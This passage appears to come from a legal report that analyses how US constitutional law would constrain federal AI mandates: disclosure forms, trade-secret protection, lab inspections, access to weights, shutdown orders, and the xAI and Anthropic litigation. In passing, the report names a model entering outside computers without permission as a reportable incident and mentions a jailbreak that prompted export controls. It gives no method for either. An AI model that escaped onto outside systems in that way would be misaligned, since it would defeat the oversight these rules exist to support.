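The judges heard the appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The climate ruling, issued nine days before the hearing, should help California because a training data summary mostly states facts about the developer's own product. But the court could affirm simply because Bernal acted reasonably at an early stage of the case. It would then leave the choice between *Zauderer* and intermediate scrutiny for another case, as it did in the drug and climate cases.

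### A form with five questions

Suppose the Secretary of Commerce drew up a form with five questions for every developer above the compute threshold. The table gives the likely result in the Ninth Circuit if the answers go only to the Secretary and if the developer must post them on its website.

| Question | Confidential report | Published report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many arithmetic operations did you use to train the model? | Almost certainly valid | Probably valid |
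| 2. In the past year, has anyone stolen the model's weights, or has the model entered an outside computer without permission? What happened? | Almost certainly valid | Probably valid |
| 3. What safety tests did you run, and what were the results? | Probably valid | Probably valid |
| 4. What safeguards did you add, and why did you choose them? | Probably valid | Uncertain |
| 5. How likely is the model to cause catastrophic harm, and is that risk acceptable? | Uncertain | Probably invalid |

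The amount of computing power is as close to pure fact as any answer on the form. Officials need the number to know which models the law covers, much as tax officials need to know a company's income. The government would find it harder to justify publishing the number, because courts don't accept consumer curiosity alone as a substantial interest. It could argue that computing power gives customers a rough idea of what a model can do, and answering puts almost no burden on the developer.

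Whether an incident happened is also a question of fact, but the wording of the question matters. The question above names two events that either happened or did not. If it asked instead about any "serious safety problem", the developer would first have to decide what is serious. The climate case suggests another limit. A break-in at the developer's own data center resembles a Scope 1 emission, but an attack by a stranger using a downloaded copy of the model is more like Scope 3, because the developer may know only what has been reported in the news. Congress could avoid most of this problem by requiring developers to report only the incidents they know of.

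Test results are facts about the past even when experts disagree about their meaning. A developer might object that publishing a high score on a hacking test amounts to calling its own product dangerous, but Koh's point about nutrition labels is a good answer as long as the developer can add its own explanation. If the law made the developer print "high risk" next to the score, the rule would look more like the one in the conflict minerals case. Even the bare score might face intermediate or strict scrutiny in the D.C. Circuit, which confines *Zauderer* to advertising and labels. A developer might therefore prefer to challenge a published report there and a confidential one in California.

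The question about safeguards calls for both a description and an explanation. *Stolfi* supports requiring both, because a company's actual reasons are historical facts. Similarly, in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit rejected a First Amendment challenge to a rule making companies explain why they had bought back their own shares, although it faulted the rule on other grounds. But Bea would probably object to the request for reasons, and the Supreme Court may yet agree with him. The climate ruling is also a warning, because SB 261 required companies to report what they were doing about a risk, and it failed as a whole. The plan in the model published report has the same weakness. The safest law would require a developer to post the plan it actually follows, without telling it which dangers to treat as likely.

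The last question asks for a prediction and then for a view on how much danger society should tolerate. If the report is confidential, the developer would cite *NetChoice*, where keeping the assessments confidential did not save the requirement. The government could reply that an engineer's estimate that a bridge may fall is a professional judgment, not a political statement, and that the danger of a model breaking into a power grid has nothing to do with censoring anyone. That reply is fairly strong for the part about how likely the harm is, but very weak for the part about whether the risk is acceptable.

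Even under strict scrutiny, the government might be able to defend the confidential version, because the developer may know things about its model that no official could find out in time. The published version would be much harder to defend because the government has less restrictive alternatives. The developer could give its opinion to the Secretary in private, or the Secretary could publish the government's own assessment, much as the Court suggested in *Riley*.

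Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, tie them to the product, and avoid imposing the government's view of a disputed issue. The last question could follow that advice with a small change. Many developers already have policies listing abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without stronger safeguards. The form could ask whether the model showed any of those abilities in the developer's own tests, and what the developer did next. This would give officials most of what they need, and the developer would be reporting a conclusion it had already reached. H.R. 9925 partly takes this approach by requiring developers to publish their risk assessments and the results. But the bill also requires them to assess catastrophic risk, so a developer could still argue that the government had compelled it to form the opinion as well as publish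 it.

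## Trade secrets, inspections and searches

A reporting rule can satisfy the First Amendment and still harm a developer, because a description of a training run may show rivals how to copy it. Two other parts of the Constitution protect business information. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and the Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

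Neither trade secret protection nor the Fourth Amendment is likely to block the confidential report requirement, and the published report is fairly safe from challenge because developers may leave out trade secrets. The Fourth Amendment matters more for powers that officials would want for enforcing the four mandates but that the mandates don't mention, such as entering a laboratory.

### Monsanto's pesticide data

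A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors don't know it. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it had to give the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. In 1978 Congress let the agency disclose most such data and use it to judge rivals' applications. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on when the company submitted the data:

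- Before October 1972, the statute did not mention the disclosure of safety data. A separate criminal law punished officials who leaked trade secrets without authority, but the Court did not consider that a promise of confidentiality. Disclosing this data would take nothing.
- From 1972 to 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the statute barred the agency from disclosing them. Monsanto had relied on that promise, so disclosure could be a taking.
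- After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency could disclose its data and submitted it anyway to get a registration. Disclosure would take nothing.

The Court reasoned that before 1972, a company in a heavily regulated industry should have expected the government to disclose its safety data someday. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point. In a passage posted by the O'Connor Institute, she replied that the industry was no less regulated after 1972, when the Court thought Monsanto could expect secrecy. The majority answered that the government had expressly promised confidentiality in the later period. But her objection would help an AI developer that gave the government data under a statute that did not mention confidentiality, since few people would call AI heavily regulated.

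The confidential report comes with such a promise, because the Secretary "shall keep this information confidential". If Congress later removed that protection and published the old reports, it might have to compensate developers for any trade secrets in them. It could publish reports filed after the change at much less risk.

Even a developer with a good takings claim against a federal reporting rule would usually get money, not an order blocking the rule. The trial judge in Monsanto's case had stopped the agency from using the 1978 provisions. The Supreme Court held that this was a mistake because Monsanto could seek compensation under the Tucker Act, which allows such suits against the United States.

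### Cigarette recipes and drug prices

When the government physically takes property, it almost always has to pay. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court applied this rule to federal officials' demand for 47 percent of a family's raisin crop. When the government only restricts what owners can do with their property, courts usually weigh three factors: the economic harm to the owner, how far the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. These factors come from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal. The terminal's owner lost, partly because it could still run the station at a profit.

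The leading victory for a company with trade secrets is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand in order of weight, and the state could publish the lists if that might reduce risks to public health. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, held the law unconstitutional. Judge Torruella's lead opinion applied the *Penn Central* factors and concluded that the companies had guarded their recipes closely, that publication would destroy the recipes' value, and that the state had not shown that it needed to publish them in full to protect smokers. He also rejected the state's comparison with *Monsanto*, because being allowed to keep selling a lawful product was not a benefit that could make up for the loss.

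The Ninth Circuit was much less sympathetic to the companies in *Stolfi*, the challenge to Oregon's drug price reports. Oregon may publish a drug company's trade secrets if the public interest requires it. By December 2023, companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets and the state had published none. The trial judge still held that any such publication without compensation would be an unconstitutional taking. All three appeals judges disagreed, including Judge Bea, who dissented on the speech claim.

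PhRMA had brought a facial challenge, so it had to show that every possible publication would be a taking. Judge Koh found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported such a broad claim. Drug companies work in a heavily regulated industry, and Oregon law had allowed disclosure of trade secrets in the public interest for decades. If a secret consisted of a collection of facts, the state might publish a few of them and leave most of the secret's value intact. The public's need for some information might also outweigh a company's interest in keeping it secret. A company could still bring an as-applied challenge if the state posted the company's most valuable formula on its website.

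Koh and Torruella disagreed about whether access to a market counts as a benefit. Koh reasoned that a company unwilling to risk its secrets could stop selling in Oregon, much as Monsanto could have sold its pesticides only abroad. She acknowledged that *Horne* gave PhRMA some support, since the Court there refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a government benefit. But the Court had distinguished raisins from hazardous products sold on condition that the maker disclose safety information. The government would surely argue that advanced AI is hazardous, though that argument failed for cigarettes in the First Circuit. Treating market access as a benefit also makes more sense for a developer that sells access to its model than for one that trains a model only for its own use and gets nothing from the government in return.

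### Why xAI's claim was too thin

xAI made a similar claim against California's law on training data summaries, which has no exception for trade secrets. Judge Bernal accepted that details about datasets could be trade secrets but found the company's claims "generalized" and "abstract", according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*. xAI had conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reported.

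xAI's conduct also weakened its case. The day after it sued, it posted a brief summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries too. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, pointed out that if California accepts disclosures that general, xAI would have to explain why its own would reveal more. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, gave the example of a company that has invented a better way to filter data. It could disclose that it filters its data without explaining the method.

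xAI told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI. That is plausible, since the name of one obscure archive might save a competitor months of searching. But a judge would need an example, and xAI could ask to file one under seal. It may not get the chance soon, because Bernal has paused the case in his court during the appeal.

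xAI's best argument may be that the law reaches back to models released since January 2022, and a company can't avoid disclosure by deciding now not to have released them. Hattingh answered that AI regulation was in its infancy when xAI developed its methods, so the company could not reasonably assume that disclosure rules would never come. This reasoning goes a little too far, because it would give the newest industries the least protection for their secrets, although they have had the least warning of what the government might demand. A federal rule that covered only future models would largely avoid the problem.

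### Telling an agency and telling the public

Publication can destroy a trade secret. In *Monsanto*, the Court explained that owners lose their property right when they reveal a secret to people who have no duty to protect it. A Secretary who must keep a report confidential has that duty, so a confidential report usually doesn't destroy the secret. Hattingh suggested that California might have met some of the public's need by requiring disclosure only to regulators. A developer could use that alternative to argue that publication was unnecessary.

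Congress could also allow partial disclosure. The 1978 pesticide law made safety data available to qualified people who asked for it, but generally not to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies. It also protected most information about manufacturing processes. An AI law could similarly let approved outside researchers read safety test results while keeping the description of the training run, which is more like a manufacturing process, inside the department.

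Developers would still worry about what happens to a report after they file it. Anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that this exemption covers information that a business keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The model mandate provides that assurance, but it doesn't clearly stop the Secretary from using one developer's test results to judge a rival's license application. The pesticide law of 1972 restricted that kind of use, and the Court held that violating the restriction could be a taking.

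Developers can leave trade secrets out of the published report, which avoids most of these problems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on catastrophic AI risks, also allows this, as Sokhansanj noted. But a developer might call nearly everything a trade secret, and the mandate doesn't provide a way to settle disputes over such claims. The 1972 pesticide law let a company go to court before the agency disclosed data that the company had marked as secret. Congress could copy that provision, which would protect developers but leave the final decision to a court.

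### Routine reports and surprise demands

The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as people, but it gives companies little protection against routine reporting requirements. After the Federal Trade Commission ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices, it told them to file reports showing how they had complied. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld the demand. An agency may require information if it has authority to investigate the subject, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant.

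*California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974) applied similar reasoning to an entire industry. Federal rules required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000, and the Court held that this did not violate the banks' Fourth Amendment rights. A court would probably treat the confidential report the same way, because it covers a short list of subjects, all about the developer's own model and closely related to the danger Congress wants to prevent.

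However, Justice Powell, who voted with the majority in *California Bankers*, warned that much broader reports on people's finances would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal judge blocked a city law that would have required home-rental websites to hand over detailed data about their New York hosts every month, even when the city had no reason to suspect particular hosts. A rule requiring an AI company to submit all its users' conversations would be much closer to that law than to a rule requiring reports on safety tests.

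Courts are also stricter when officials can demand records on the spot. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer who asked. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because owners had no chance to take an objection to a neutral decision-maker before they had to comply. The Court thought this protection would burden the police very little, because most owners would hand over the records and officers who feared tampering could guard them until someone ruled on the objection.

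### A training log, a lab visit and a copy of the weights

Suppose a federal AI law also let the Secretary demand a developer's training log, send evaluators into its laboratory, and access its model weights, all without a warrant.

A training log records what happened during a training run, including the computing power used, the settings and any failures. If every developer had to submit a standard extract each quarter, a court would probably treat it as a routine report under *Morton Salt*. If an agency could demand the whole log at any time, the developer would need a chance to contest the demand before complying, as *Patel* requires. That chance would also have to be usable in practice, and a developer facing penalties as high as the $10 million a day in H.R. 9925 could hardly afford to test whether the demand was lawful. Congress could fix this by suspending the penalties until a judge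 or hearing officer had ruled, while requiring the developer to preserve the log.

Entering a laboratory is more intrusive. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner but said the inspector could get a warrant without evidence of a violation if he showed that he had chosen the business under a neutral plan. The Secretary could likewise plan to visit every developer above the compute threshold once a year. A warrant would then be easy to get, so requiring one would hardly hinder the government unless it needed to act within hours.

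Developers might add a takings claim based on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which held that California took farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land. That claim would probably fail, because the Court made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections, which governments have long required in exchange for permits. Evaluators who stayed in the building all year, or who worked for a competitor, would be harder to fit within that exception.

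How the Fourth Amendment limits government access to model weights depends on the kind of access. Officials can test a released model through its public website without conducting a search, just as an undercover officer can buy a magazine in a shop. To test an unreleased model on the company's computers, they would need the company's consent, a warrant, or a demand that the company could challenge before complying. The review in the June 2026 executive order is voluntary, so a developer could object under the Fourth Amendment only if officials had coerced its consent.

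The power to demand a copy of the weights would be the hardest of these powers to defend. The government would hold the developer's most valuable asset, and anyone who stole the copy could run the model. A judge might find the demand unreasonable if evaluators could do the same work at the developer's laboratory. The developer could also argue that the government had taken possession of its property, as in *Horne*. The government would reply that the developer still had its own copy and could sell as much access as before, and that the weights remained secret. That is a good reply if officials delete the copy after testing, but the precedents do not settle how to treat a copy the government keeps permanently.

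### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

Officials could inspect AI developers without a warrant if courts treated AI development as a closely regulated industry. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police entered a Brooklyn junkyard to check its records, found stolen cars and arrested the owner. The Supreme Court upheld the search because people who go into a closely regulated business know that inspectors will come. Even in such an industry, the government must have a substantial interest, surprise inspections must be necessary for the regulation to work, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion about when, where and what they search.

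The case against treating AI as a closely regulated industry starts with *Patel*, where the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although they needed licenses and had to follow many rules on sanitation and prices. No general federal statute requires AI developers to get licenses or authorizes inspections of them, and a duty to publish safety plans doesn't give a company reason to expect inspections. Even a new licensing law might not make AI closely regulated. In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit held that medicine as a whole is not closely regulated, even though every doctor needs a license.

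The government would respond first that advanced AI is dangerous. The *Patel* Court remarked that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and Congress could make detailed findings that advanced AI does. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which upheld surprise inspections of mines, the Court also rejected the idea that only old industries can count as closely regulated, giving nuclear power as an example of a new industry that might need such inspections. Lower courts have treated more kinds of business as closely regulated than the Supreme Court has. Justice Scalia's dissent in *Patel* listed pharmacies, nursing homes and rabbit dealers as examples.

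AI development probably doesn't qualify today as a closely regulated industry, a category in which the government can sometimes inspect businesses without a warrant. It might qualify if Congress passed a law that required licenses, detailed safety standards and regular inspections, and that covered only developers of the most dangerous models. The government would still have to show why it needed to inspect without warning. That would be easier for a log that someone could delete in seconds than for a safety test that takes weeks and requires the company's help. A law that provided for quick warrants would avoid most of this uncertainty.

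### Why a company can't plead self-incrimination

A report on a stolen model or a botched test might expose a developer to prosecution, but the company can't refuse to file it on that ground. The Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate oneself belongs only to individuals, as the Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906). In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Court reaffirmed that the person who holds a company's records can't use the right to withhold them either. Braswell, the president and sole shareholder of two companies, had to hand over their records even if doing so might incriminate him, but prosecutors could not tell a jury that he had produced them.

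Employees keep the right against self-incrimination when officials question them. An engineer could refuse to tell evaluators whether she had ignored a warning if her answer might help convict her of a crime. The company would still have to turn over the message that warned her and find someone else to complete the report.

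## Clear rules and fair procedure

A law that does not infringe speech or property rights can still fail in court because people cannot tell what it requires, or because officials enforce it without hearing from the people or companies affected. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and this protects companies as well as people.

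The shutdown order is the most vulnerable of the four model mandates to a due process challenge because it never gives the developer a hearing. A court would probably let the Secretary act first in a real emergency but would require a prompt hearing afterward. The license and the two reporting mandates face a smaller risk, that a court would find them too vague, and Congress could remove most of that risk with better definitions.

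### When a law is too vague

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or if it is "so standardless that it authorizes or encourages seriously discriminatory enforcement". The Supreme Court applied that test in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012). The FCC had long tolerated a single swear word on live television. In 2004 it announced that even one could be indecent, and it then applied the new policy to programs that Fox and ABC had already broadcast. The Court set aside the commission's decisions because the broadcasters could not have known the rule when they aired the programs.

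Courts demand less clarity from rules for businesses. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a village ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that a business can study a rule in advance and ask the regulator what it means. Laws that restrict speech or carry prison terms have to be clearer, although it helps if the penalties apply only to willful violations, as the prison terms in H.R. 9925 do.

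Two recent technology cases show how hard it is to win a vagueness challenge. A law is vague only if people can't tell what fact the prosecutor has to prove. Defense Distributed argued that no one could apply the phrase "may be used" in New Jersey's ban on sharing files for 3D-printed guns, since a file that works for one programmer may be useless to another. Judge Krause answered that a file either can program a printer to make gun parts or it can't, no matter who has it. Prosecutors might struggle to prove that in a close case, but she said the remedy is the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

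xAI attacked the phrase "high-level summary" in California's training data law. Judge Bernal thought the phrase was probably clear enough because a list of twelve topics follows it, according to the extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*. xAI objected that the list was incomplete, but he replied that a law can be clear enough with no list at all. The company also called the word "dataset" unclear after using it with ease throughout its own complaint. Bernal left one of its better points for later: the law refers in some places to data used to "train" a model and in others to data used to "develop" it, and he wanted evidence of how the industry uses those words.

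These rulings would help the government defend both model reports. The words most open to challenge are "serious" and "prompt", in the confidential report's requirement of prompt notice of any serious safety incident. A court would probably accept those words in a rule for a few sophisticated companies that can ask the Secretary for guidance. H.R. 9925 is easier to defend because it sets a 72-hour deadline and gives examples of critical incidents.

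### Numbers, judgments and secret tests

A compute threshold gives developers excellent notice because they plan training runs months ahead and can estimate whether a run will exceed 10^26 operations. The law should still define which operations count, for instance whether a developer must include an abandoned run or later retraining, but an agency could settle that by regulation before anyone faced a penalty.

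"Unacceptable risk" is much less clear, though how much this matters depends on where the phrase appears. Under a licensing law, the developer knows to apply and wait for an answer. The vague phrase guides the Secretary's decision, so the developer's better argument is that it invites favoritism. If Congress instead made it a crime to release any model that posed an unacceptable risk, the developer would have to guess which models the law covered and could go to prison for guessing wrong.

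The government would defend such a crime by citing a passage in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Supreme Court struck down a sentencing law about crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, largely because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime. But the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A prosecutor could argue that test results for a particular model are likewise facts about a real case. The developer would reply that "substantial" refers to the size of a risk, but whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on who is judging it. Congress could settle how large the harm must be by specifying figures for deaths and damage, but it would also have to say how likely the harm must be.

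Secret criteria are an even worse basis for punishment. The classified tests in the June 2026 executive order deprive no one of anything, because that review is voluntary. If Congress made the review compulsory and kept the tests secret, a developer could not know whether the law covered its model. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit threw out a $25,000 fine because the company could not have learned the EPA's reading of an unclear rule before being penalized. The government could solve this problem without revealing its tests by telling each developer privately that its model is covered and penalizing only what the developer does afterward. But a developer that can't see the criteria can't easily show that officials misapplied them, so it would need a fair chance to contest the decision.

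### When a developer is entitled to a hearing

A right to a hearing usually arises when officials single someone out and take away liberty or property. The government doesn't have to give every company a hearing before it adopts a general rule, so Congress could set the compute threshold without hearing from each developer.

Property here includes more than land and goods. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin state university hired David Roth to teach for one year, then declined to rehire him and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to a hearing, because people have property in a benefit only if they have a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, and nothing entitled Roth to a second year.

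A license that someone already holds usually meets that test. Georgia suspended the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the damages claimed, regardless of whether they were at fault. A clergyman who drove to serve three rural communities faced suspension after a five-year-old girl rode her bicycle into the side of his car. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Court held that a license may become essential to earning a living once the state issues it, so Georgia had to hold a hearing on his possible liability before suspending his license.

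A developer that held a release license could rely on *Bell* if the Secretary tried to revoke it. An applicant is in a weaker position. The Secretary "shall" grant the model license to a developer that makes the required showing. That wording suggests an entitlement, but "unreasonable risk" leaves so much to the Secretary's judgment that a court could rule either way. A developer facing a shutdown order would not need to prove such an entitlement, because it would already own the model and have contracts with its customers.

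Courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is due. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first holding a hearing. The Court ruled for the government because the agency's decision rested mostly on medical reports, Eldridge could respond in writing before the payments stopped, and he could get a full hearing afterward.

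For a large developer, the private interest might be most of its revenue. The risk of a mistake is also substantial, because experts disagree about what a test score means and the developer usually knows its model best. A written exchange of a few days would catch many errors with little burden. The government's strongest argument against it is that the danger is too urgent to allow the delay.

### Acting first in an emergency

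In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten. The warehouse company wanted a hearing before the city destroyed them. The Supreme Court held that Chicago could destroy the poultry first, because people might eat it in the meantime and the owner could sue afterward if the inspectors were wrong.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is a closer model for AI. A federal law let the Secretary of the Interior immediately stop a mining operation that created an imminent danger to public health or safety. The Court upheld this power because it thought the statute defined the danger specifically enough to limit mistakes, and because the mine operator could get a decision on temporary relief within five days, followed by a fuller hearing and review in court.

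The later hearing has to come soon enough to be useful. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after his horse failed a drug test. The Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a full hearing, but it ruled for him because state law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterward and he could have served the whole suspension before getting one. The Court was more lenient in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), allowing up to 90 days for a decision on whether a suspended bank president could return, but a grand jury had already indicted him, which made a baseless suspension less likely.

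The model shutdown order would meet the first requirement in these cases, since the Secretary must find an imminent risk of catastrophic harm. But it does not provide for a hearing afterward, and a court would probably refuse to enforce it for long unless the Secretary offered one. The order also gives the developer 24 hours to comply. The Secretary could hear the developer's objections by telephone during that time, so the government would have trouble claiming that it had no time to hear them first.

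H.R. 9925 does much better, because a developer could get a hearing and a decision within about 40 days. That is slower than under the mining law but well within the time allowed in *Mallen*, so a court would probably uphold the procedure. The developer's best counterargument would be that no grand jury or other independent body checks the Secretary's first decision. A five-day procedure for temporary relief, copied from the mining law, would answer most of that objection.

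### Secret evidence and national security

The government can withhold some evidence from a company for national security reasons, but the company still has a right to respond. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases, raised security concerns, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Ralls had met with the committee but never learned what evidence the committee was relying on.

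The D.C. Circuit held that this denied Ralls due process. The government could withhold classified material, but it had to tell the company what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The court also rejected the argument that Ralls had no protected property because it had bought the projects knowing that the president might undo the deal. An AI developer could cite that part of the ruling if the government made the same argument about a model the developer had released knowing that the government might object.

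The same court extended this rule in August 2026. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, on a public list of Chinese military companies, which barred it from some federal contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) held that the damage to Hesai's reputation and the loss of its right to compete for those contracts together were a loss of liberty. The Pentagon therefore should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and heard its reply before making the listing final.

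The Pentagon argued that a company with advance warning might hide its ties to the Chinese government. Garcia wanted a "particularized" reason to think Hesai would do so, and noted that it was publicly traded and already knew it was under scrutiny. He contrasted the case with one about a yacht, which the owner could have sailed away if officials had warned him before seizing it. The Pentagon also said that a hearing would have made no difference, but Garcia refused to assume that when the company had never had a chance to respond.

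### The June 2026 letter

The export-control letter of June 12 gave Anthropic clear notice of its new duties but almost no time to dispute them. The government did not publish the letter or publicly explain its reasons, as Just Security noted soon afterward.

Government lawyers might first argue that the letter took nothing the Constitution protects. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, the Supreme Court said that no one has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. That argument is serious when applied to customers abroad, but weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States and for the American customers who lost access because the company couldn't comply in any other way. The government would call the American customers' loss an indirect effect, though.

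If Anthropic had a protected interest, the result would depend on how urgent the danger was. Anthropic could hardly have hidden a service used worldwide, so the model differs from the yacht. The government would have to compare it to the rotten poultry and argue that foreign spies might exploit the jailbreak at any time. But officials had taken no action against an OpenAI model on which the same technique worked, and even a short conversation with Anthropic might have exposed a mistake. A judge would still hesitate to second-guess the government's actions during the first weekend of a claimed security emergency, but the government's position would have become harder to defend each day it offered no formal way to contest the order.

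Legion, the customer that sued, would have had a weak due process claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government withdrew a nursing home's right to public funds, so its elderly residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly.

### Anthropic's supply-chain-risk label

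Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has produced the only court rulings on fair procedure for an AI developer, and they conflict. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk and said that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designations that followed were made under two statutes with different rules on court review, which led to separate cases in California and Washington, D.C.

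Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the company learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. A four-page memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and Lin thought the company could easily have corrected the error if officials had asked. She accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before a hearing, and that many designations under this statute won't require a hearing beforehand. But she saw no urgency in this case, because the Pentagon tested each new model and decided when to install it.

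The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the other statute, which normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a decision but lets the Secretary delay both for an "urgent national security interest". Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received a notice on March 4 and the written determination on March 19. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25, Judge Gregory Katsas held for a 2–1 majority that this procedure was sufficient because the Pentagon had promptly told the company about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and had then given it a fair chance to object.

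The two judges also disagreed about retaliation. A company claiming retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Lin found that it had not proved this. The memo included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and just after the designation an official told the company that a deal was very close, which would be odd if the government suspected it of sabotage. Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He pointed out that Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes blocked tasks that government users requested.

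Lin's account of the motive is more convincing for the broadest measures, because a ban on all business with military contractors has little to do with one contract term. The government conceded in her court that no statute authorized that ban. Katsas was reviewing a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. His ruling on notice is harder to reconcile with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier, although the statute in *Hesai* had no clause on urgent cases.

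On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the Secretary had skipped the notice that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive since 2018.

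Even if Katsas's decision stands, it would give the government only limited help in defending the model mandates. The Pentagon was choosing its suppliers, and a buyer has more freedom than a regulator, whose shutdown order stops a company from selling to anyone. If the Secretary refused a license soon after a developer criticized the president, the government couldn't attribute the refusal to a contract term and would have to rely on its safety evidence. But most officials don't state their motives on social media, and without such statements a developer would find it much harder to prove retaliation.

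### Fines and juries

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "suits at common law", which include many government suits for money penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused hedge fund manager George Jarkesy of misleading investors, tried the case before its own administrative judge, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury in federal court because the claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud suit.

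*Jarkesy* did not overrule *Atlas Roofing v. Occupational Safety Commission* (1977), which let an agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury because Congress had created safety duties unknown to the common law. A fine for releasing a model without a license looks more like the one in *Atlas Roofing*, while a fine for lying in a safety report looks more like the one in *Jarkesy*.

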